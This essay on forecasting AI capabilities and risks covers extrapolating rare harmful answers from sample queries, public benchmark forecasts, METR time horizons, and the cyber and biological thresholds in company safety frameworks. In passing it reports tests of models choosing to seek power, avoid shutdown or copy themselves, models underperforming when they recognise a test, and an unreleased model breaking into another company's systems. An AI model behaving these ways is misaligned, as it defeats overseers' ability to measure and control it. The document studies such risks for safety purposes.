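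Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst one succeeds 1% of the time, and the worst in a typical hundred succeeds 0.01% of the time. As powers of ten, these chances are $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$, so the exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If it keeps halving, we get:

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
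| 100,000 | 32% |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no harmful answer at all. But with 100,000 queries of the same kind, somebody would probably find one that works about a third of the time. (In practice, the researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test, not just two.)

The chance of success can also accumulate over many weak queries, as it does over repeated attempts at one problem. Jones and colleagues found that the overall risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed.

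### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others was to draw a harmful answer, for two versions of Claude and their base models. For most of this work, they measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate it directly without generating thousands of answers.

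Forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

A factor of 50 is a large error, but the method did better on a question closer to what a company would ask: if a test finds no query that succeeds more than, say, half the time, how common are such queries? Its typical error on this question was a factor of about 6, while the bell curve was off by a factor of several thousand. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

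The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They gave it many instructions about its role, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and forecast the highest chance that any set of instructions would lead it to choose the bad option. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that these forecasts had an average error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. But that average includes cases in which the bad behaviour had already appeared in testing. In the other cases, which are the ones that need a forecast, the errors were 0.14 against 0.18.

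### When the queries change

These forecasts all assume that the queries in use are of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries, and didn't test what happens when attackers learn from failed attempts and change their approach, or when people start using a model for something new. A new trick for getting past a model's safeguards could raise the chance of success for thousands of queries at once, and the line fitted to the old queries would not predict the increase.

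*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that slight changes to a query could alter the chance of a harmful answer, and that some queries produced one only after 10,000 or more attempts. OpenAI has tried to make tests more realistic by simulating how people use its models, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this method loses precision when the behaviour is very rare. A company therefore needs both realistic queries and a way to extrapolate from them.

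Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the riskiest queries after release and updating the forecast as real queries come in. This would catch a gradual change in how people use the model, but it would help less with a sudden one, because the first sign of a new attack might be a harmful answer that somebody has already received.

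## Public forecasts of AI capability and how they turned out

The forecasters discussed so far mostly had access to the model itself or to smaller versions of it. People outside the AI companies usually have neither, and they ask more broadly what the best model anywhere will be able to do by a given date. The answer depends on how abilities grow with scale, but also on how much companies spend, what they invent and when they publish. Since 2021, several groups have made numerical forecasts that we can check against what happened.

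### A mathematics score that arrived on deadline day

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest to forecast the best AI scores on four tests as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per test. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, the best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On the exam questions in MMLU, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, although Hypermind's software limited how wide some of the distributions could be. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on a video test, but slower on a test of recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model.

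Nearly all of the error on MATH came from one Google model, Minerva, whose score became public on the day of the deadline. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. When progress comes in steps this large, a forecast for a single date is a poor test of the forecaster. But the longer-range forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. The contestants had expected about 52% in 2025, and Minerva came within two points of that figure three years early. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score. The group had given only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by then.

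The next year's forecasts were better. In July 2022, Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023 and explained the reasons for them. The MATH forecast was slightly high, with the result of 69.6% falling at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU forecast was slightly low, with the result at the 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models would already give about 74%.

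*Superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, also had trouble forecasting scores on these tests. In the first stage of a 2022 tournament, they gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, but it passed that level by June 2023. Many of them apparently hadn't heard about Minerva when they answered, while the AI experts in the tournament had. AI moves so fast that missing a few weeks of news can matter more than general forecasting skill.

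### Trend lines and crowds in 2025

In February 2025, researchers from the MATS research programme and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, forecast how AI agents would score on three tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems to fix, and Cybench consists of tasks from hacking competitions. RE-Bench consists of open-ended problems in machine-learning research, and a score of 1 represents the level of human experts.

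Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, first compared six methods on 38 older models. The one they chose predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date $t$, then predicts the test score from the rating:

$$\text{rating}=ct+d,\qquad \text{score}=\sigma(e\times\text{rating}+f).$$

The rating reflects how often people prefer a chatbot's answers to those of its rivals. $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve, and the other letters are fitted constants. This method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points on the older tests, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date.

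Around the same time, 421 people forecast the end-of-2025 scores in a survey by AI Digest. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI later published the results, which also make it possible to score the Apollo forecasts.

| Test | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for end of 2025 | Best score at end of 2025 |
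|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | no forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | no forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

(The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems.)

Errors in time are easier to compare than errors in score. Pimpale and colleagues also gave dates for higher scores, such as 90% on Cybench around December 2026. Interpolating along their curves between the two forecasts gives the date when they expected each actual result. They expected the SWE-bench result a few months too early, the Cybench result about half a year too late and the RE-Bench result well over a year too late. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method ignored the extra computing power that newer models spend on each answer. Their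 uncertainty was also very wide, with a 95% range for reaching a RE-Bench score of 1 that ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

The survey's median forecast was nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was furthest off on Cybench, the test closest to a dangerous capability. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny that might follow. They were partly forecasting what companies would publish, which a forecaster can get wrong even while understanding the technology.

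Both SWE-bench forecasts were too high. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed models could reach 100%, but faulty questions probably cap the score at 90 to 95%. This doesn't fully explain the 81% result, because the models Epoch AI tested had together solved 87% of the problems at least once.

### Danger levels and virology

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three happened. The Brier score of these forecasts is 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.5 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill. One way for a model to reach the high level was to give meaningful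 help to people with only basic training in biology, which respondents didn't expect.

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

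Specialists in biology made a similar mistake to the survey's respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about several AI milestones. Most expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025, within months of these forecasts. Models had probably also met a second milestone, on long written questions about biological threats.

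The median expert had also estimated a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, rising fivefold to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. An official who read only the first number and assumed the milestone was years away would have been using an estimate that was already out of date by the experts' own reasoning. Nobody can yet tell whether 1.5% was right, because a single year without such an epidemic would be expected at either figure.

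### Seven hours or twenty-seven

A forecast that extends a trend can fail because the forecaster measured the rate badly, the rate later changed, or the test ran out of hard questions. The most widely quoted trend in AI has had all three problems.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then has models try the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which METR's fitted curve gives the model a certain chance of success. A 50% horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person an hour, not that the model works for an hour.

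In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the best 50% horizon at about an hour and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t)=H_0\,2^{t/d}.$$

A horizon of 1 hour that doubles every 7 months would reach about 7 hours after 20 months, in November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

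| Doubling time | One hour in March 2025 becomes, by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours |
| 4.2 months | 27 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours |
| 3.6 months | 47 hours |

The forecast looks too low by a factor of nearly four, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If ten-hour tasks in the new set are harder for models than ten-hour tasks in the old one, the same model will have a shorter horizon on the new set. In that case, 27 hours would understate progress since March 2025, and the old forecast was even further off than it looks. Harder tasks might also help explain why a doubling time of 3.6 months, counted from one hour, gives 47 hours instead of 27. But the mismatch doesn't measure how much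 harder the new tasks are, because a trend fitted to many models need not pass exactly through any two points.

A fair comparison requires running the same models on both sets of tasks. METR did this for an earlier change in January 2026, when it went from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR (2026) then combined the old scores of early models with the new scores of later ones, and the long-run doubling time was still 196 days. This check works only while the best models still score differently on the old tasks.

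### A wrong rate or a changed trend?

The seven-month doubling time was an average over six years, and METR had noted in March 2025 that progress might have sped up in 2024. The recent rate was closer to a doubling every four months, which would have produced a forecast of 32 hours. The 7-hour forecast someone would have made in March 2025 therefore used the wrong rate, although there was already some evidence for a better one.

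Someone making the same forecast in 2023 would have had no such hint. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability clearly accelerated at about the time the first *reasoning models* appeared in 2024. Companies train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Because the trend itself changed, measuring the old rate more carefully wouldn't have helped the 2023 forecaster. One such change can also make many forecasts wrong at once, so a dozen forecasts that were all too low may reflect little more than one unexpected change.

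The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in these times might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

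Equal multiples of task length aren't equal increases in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier growth in horizons was easy, which was a reason to expect a slowdown, but progress became faster.

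Other people have made forecasts about METR's numbers:

- In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. The best model then stood at about five hours. By March, a new one had reached about 12, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised the estimate to over 100 hours.
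- In a copy of a market from March 2026, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders gave a 53% chance that the doubling time for the year would be under four months. METR's November figure of 3.6 months fits that well.
- A panel of experts and superforecasters answered questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026 about the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. It stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, as described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

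Cotra's first forecast almost matched the November figure, and the correction was nearly four times that figure. This doesn't show which forecast was better, because METR had changed its tasks and the correction was about tasks like the old ones. Cotra doubted that METR could make enough long tasks of that kind to measure the horizon the correction predicted.

The panel's forecast for 2026 implies one doubling every seven months, the rate in METR's original paper. Its longer-term forecast implies slower growth. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Starting from Mythos's 3 hours and 6 minutes, even the old seven-month rate would reach eight hours in early 2027, so both groups forecast slower growth than the trend implies. The panel may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, and these forecasts aren't due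 yet.

### When a test runs out

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that even its enlarged task set was nearly saturated. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which changed Cotra's mind, had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were hard enough to locate the model's limit. A trend line drawn through such estimates can steepen or flatten without any change in the models' actual progress.

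FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, went from nearly impossible to saturated in 14 months. When it launched in July 2025 with 48 research-level problems, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By spring 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see 28 of the problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the 20 that OpenAI can't see. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

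Traders on Manifold thought this was unlikely. In a May 2026 copy of the market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, they put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year at 4%, and thought a score between 60 and 80% was most likely.

An S-shaped curve would have given a much higher forecast. On this curve, the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rises in a straight line. It rose from −2.9 (a score of 5%) to −0.5 (38%) in roughly eight months. At the same pace, it would reach 2.2 (90%) around the end of 2026. A forecaster who had considered this curve would probably have put the chance of a 90% score above 4%, although the curve is easy to pick now that the result is known, and models stall partway up many tests.

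The test had also changed. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems across all tiers, and that Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, about ten points more than on the old one. Models got no credit for right answers when the answer key was wrong, so the earlier scores understated what they could do. The correction explains some of the rise after spring, but far from all of it.

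Tier 4 scores can't be used for the next forecast, because no model can score more than 2.4 points above GPT-6 Astra. METR's newest tests include work that needs more judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models have plenty of room to improve on such tests, but the scores depend on people's opinions, and there is no long record to extrapolate from.

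Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark may be a poor forecast of what models can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons on METR's scale that were estimated from a general index of AI capability. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test, and success is often harder to check. The gap may be smaller for finding software flaws, where success is easier to check.

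## Cyber and biological capabilities: the warning tests AI companies use

Public benchmarks mostly measure general progress. The largest AI companies also run their own tests for abilities that could cause severe harm, and each has published rules for what it will do as the scores rise. These rules, usually called safety frameworks, use the present model to warn about the next one. The early versions had four parts:

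- A *capability threshold* is an ability that calls for stronger safeguards, such as being able to give a science student serious help in making a known biological weapon.
- A *warning test* is easier than the threshold, so a model should pass it first.
- A *safety margin* is the distance between the two, ideally large enough for the company to build the safeguards in time.
- A *retesting rule* limits how much extra computing power or time may pass before the next test.

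As with the traffic lights at injection sites, this works only if the yellow light comes on well before the red one.

### How long a margin of six lasts

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy used a measure called *effective computing power*, which counts both larger training runs and more efficient training methods. Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning while a model still had at most a sixth of the effective computing power it would need to become dangerous. It would test again after every fourfold increase or every three months, whichever came sooner. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

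How much time would that margin give? In an example in the 2026 version of the policy, effective computing power grows ninefold in a year, with larger runs and better methods each contributing a factor of three. At that rate, a margin of six lasts

$$12\times\frac{\ln 6}{\ln 9}\approx 9.8\text{ months}.$$

In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level on one test, and the company learns nothing more until the next test. The table shows how much of the margin would be left by that time. The second row uses the growth that Anthropic would count as a doubling of the pace of progress.

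| Growth per year | Whole margin | Left with tests every 3 months | Left with tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 9.8 months | 6.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 81 times | 4.9 months | 1.9 months | 1.1 months |

(In the last case, the fourfold rule brings the test forward to 3.8 months.)

All this assumes that the margin is six, which Anthropic couldn't show. In an October 2024 review, included in its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin. It couldn't predict a margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. It also lengthened the retesting interval from three months to six so that its teams would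 not have to rush.

A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The policy still required a margin but did not specify its size numerically.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. In it, Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic now publishes a general Risk Report every three to six months and extra analyses of some much more capable models. The policy also sets out what Anthropic thinks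 the whole industry should do, but Anthropic no longer promises to do all of it alone.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective computing power had more than doubled. The second, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced four risk levels with two, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again.

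Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The company also uses *alert thresholds*, which are easier tests that models are meant to pass before reaching the full thresholds. In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Google said that a revised model might reach the full threshold within a few months. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, still hadn't reached it, so the alert gave Google time to prepare but was a poor guide to when a model would reach the full threshold.

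### From 27% to Critical in a year

There is a fairly detailed record of the rising cyber ability of OpenAI's models. The company rated them low in 2024, on the four-level scale it then used, and medium in 2025. One of its tests is a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed system and find hidden text. The first two entries below are the scores that Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports for two models released three months apart.

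| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 scored 27% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming, scored 76% |
| December 2025 | OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model for cybersecurity |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical |
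| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a forecast of the rise from 27% to 76%, which multiplied the odds of success by 8.6. Another 8.6-fold increase in the odds would bring the score to 96%, leaving the test little room to measure further improvement.

A retesting rule based on computing power would probably have missed this rise. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates for leading models, the computing power used in training grows only about 1.5-fold in three months. OpenAI caught the rise because it tests each major model before releasing it.

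The December warning came true about two months later. But OpenAI gave no date or probability and said only that each new model "could" reach High, so no result would have proved it wrong. OpenAI had also just seen the score nearly triple, and anyone who knew that could have guessed the next level was close. The warning is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill.

A Critical model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. High is an easier threshold that a model should cross first, and OpenAI's models crossed it about six months earlier. OpenAI couldn't tell from the High rating how soon Critical would follow, and it learned about Astra's capabilities by testing Astra itself. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*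 (2026), the company cites test results from "the past few days" and expert assessments, and says it reached its conclusion the night before.

OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were ready, as the framework required. After 25 days of further testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber use. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model "a significant step up in cyber capabilities", but a change in rating doesn't show how much those capabilities improved.

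The public therefore had 27 days' notice before the release, but the company had no warning before the model existed. Earlier warning matters because a model can do damage during testing, before safeguards that begin at release take effect. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

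Outside testers have recorded a steadier rise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in December 2025 that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. It estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete doubled roughly every eight months. At that pace, the length grows by only about 30% in three months. This estimate doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, because task length and the share of exercises solved are different measures. But a trend averaged over many models is little help in predicting a large jump between two particular models.

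### Biology: warned in advance, measured poorly

OpenAI and Anthropic both published warnings about their models' biological capabilities before they tightened their safeguards. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in the safety report for its deep research tool that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It warned again in June and rated ChatGPT Agent High in July. Anthropic also said in February 2025 that there was a substantial probability its next model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet would need stronger safeguards, and it applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May. Around this time, most of the specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected much slower progress.

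The companies had the advantage of seeing the models, and their warnings came three to five months ahead. However, Anthropic strengthened the safeguards for Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, not because it had established this. That was sensible, since a biological attack would do far more harm than extra safeguards, but without knowing whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold, we can't say whether the February warning was correct.

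The most direct way to find out how dangerous a model is would be to measure how much it helps people. *Uplift* is the ratio

$$U=\frac{\text{score of people using the model}}{\text{score of people without it}}.$$

People in the second group can still use ordinary tools such as web search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, collected the published results, including these from Anthropic:

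| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a biological weapon, first study | 2.1 | not tested | not tested |
| The same kind of task, later study | 1.5 | 2.5 | not tested |
| Reconstructing a virus | 1.32 | 1.82 | 1.97 |

Uplift rose with each of these models, though the last increase was small. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was 2.1 in one study and 1.5 in another, a difference more than half as large as the rise from 1.5 to Opus 4's 2.5. Some of the published studies had only eight or ten people in each group. With groups that small, a company could easily miss a real increase or see one that wasn't there.

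Anthropic's policy does not forecast when a model might cross its higher threshold, which covers novel biological weapons. The company revised this threshold in May 2026 to match the danger it had in mind more closely. The new wording may well be better, but it makes any earlier forecast about the threshold harder to check. Earthquake forecasters avoid this problem by fixing the definition of the event before a test begins.

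### More ability from the same model

A company that forecasts only from the size of its pretraining run will miss abilities added afterwards. Fine-tuning can teach a model to use a web browser or a programming tool. Other methods let it reason for longer, divide a job into steps or choose the best of several answers. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimated how much more computing power in training would have raised scores as much as each improvement did. For most of the improvements surveyed, the estimate was more than 5 times as much, and for some it was more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

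A single improvement could therefore be worth more than the fourfold increase at which Anthropic had to retest, and a few could have used up the sixfold margin. The three-month rule was partly meant to catch such gains. The estimates predate reasoning models, and more recent work points to even larger effects on some tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' data, for example, better post-training helped models of a fixed size far more on competition mathematics than on a test of knowledge. No single multiplier can correct a forecast for post-training, because the gain depends so much on the task.

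Pretraining is still important. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently published a graph showing that the company's pretraining loss had fallen much faster over the past year or so. He proposed that AI companies agree on limits on *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, until they can understand and monitor their models better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but prefer other limits. Pachocki had already acknowledged that a perplexity limit doesn't account for advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could get around it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but predict ordinary text badly.

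In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause also suggests that much of the risk now comes after pretraining.

### Tests that ask too little of a model

Weak elicitation affects these tests too. Anthropic's 2024 review found that some of them had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much. But a small omission can matter a great deal near a threshold. If a model breaks into a system in 10% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

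$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%.$$

With a warning level of 50%, the model would trigger the warning if testers gave it ten attempts per system, but not if they gave it one. The ten-attempt test is more realistic because an attacker can usually try again.

Elicitation can also distort a trend. If testers improve their methods between two models, part of the apparent jump comes from the testing, and they would have to retest the old model with the new methods to find out how much. The scores may still rise at the right pace if testers underestimate every model by the same amount.

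Models may also underperform when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned models, along with the possibilities that models have hidden abilities and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic's case in 2024 for doing without a measured margin had depended partly on abilities changing smoothly.

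### Estimating uplift from benchmark scores

Studies with human volunteers can take months, while companies release new models much more often. Vaccaro and colleagues propose running these studies on some models and using the results to estimate the uplift from later ones. The estimate would come from a regression,

$$U\approx\beta_1B_1+\beta_2B_2+\dots+\beta_nB_n,$$

where $B_1$ to $B_n$ are scores on ordinary benchmarks and the weights $\beta$ come from models whose uplift researchers have already measured. For biology, the benchmarks might include graduate-level exams and tests of how well a model follows instructions. For cyberattacks, they might include programming and writing exploits. Once a new model had its benchmark scores, the estimate would cost almost nothing. The company would run a study with people only as a spot check or when the estimate exceeded a set limit.

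The idea is sensible, but Vaccaro and colleagues haven't fitted the formula to any data, and very little suitable data exists. The published ratios cover at most three models on any one task. With three models and three benchmarks, a regression will nearly always fit perfectly, even if the benchmarks have nothing to do with biology. A new model will also tend to score higher than any model used in the fit, and the estimate is least reliable in that range.

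Because uplift is a ratio, its maximum depends on how well people do without the model. If they score 40 out of 100, uplift can't exceed 2.5, however good the model is, but if they score 10, it can reach 10. An estimate from one task therefore can't simply be applied to a harder one. If nobody can do the task without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, but a regression can't use an infinite value.

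They also want researchers to reverse the usual priorities of statistics, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They say a study should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give a factor of five as an example. Even with good data, the regression would give its estimate only after somebody had trained the new model and run the benchmarks. That is early enough to decide whether to release the model, but not whether to train it.

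### An alarm before release

The companies have a reasonable case that their tests work. OpenAI and Anthropic warned about biological capabilities months before they applied stronger safeguards, and OpenAI did the same for the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI released Astra to the public only after testing it further and strengthening its protections. OpenAI says its framework has guided it through these changes, and the record up to release largely supports this.

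The record of warnings before training is much weaker. OpenAI noticed the rise from 27% to 76% only after it had happened, and it recognised Astra's ability in Astra itself rather than in a precursor. None of the warnings included an estimate of how large the next step would be. Anthropic had tried to define its margin in numbers but couldn't measure it. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied more on subjective judgement than it would like.

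These warnings are another short list of successes. To estimate a false-alarm rate, we would need to know every time a company privately expected a model to cross a threshold, and whether it did. Companies could make this possible by publishing, before each large training run, the probability that the new model will cross each threshold, and by keeping the thresholds and tests the same until the result is known. At present, the tests are better thought of as warnings about existing models than as forecasts of future ones.

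### Six weeks and fourteen days

A company can gain time by slowing down, even without a forecast. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, though no warning test triggered the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

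The effect on the arrival of dangerous abilities may be much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI development might unfold, estimated a median delay of two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the pause, so the company doesn't lose six weeks of progress. The group expects a larger effect from Anthropic's other new measure, a waiting period (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

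The company has adopted the waiting period only as an experiment. If it kept to the rule while AI increasingly sped up its own development, Lifland reports, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. All these figures depend on one forecasting model of a process that nobody has observed.

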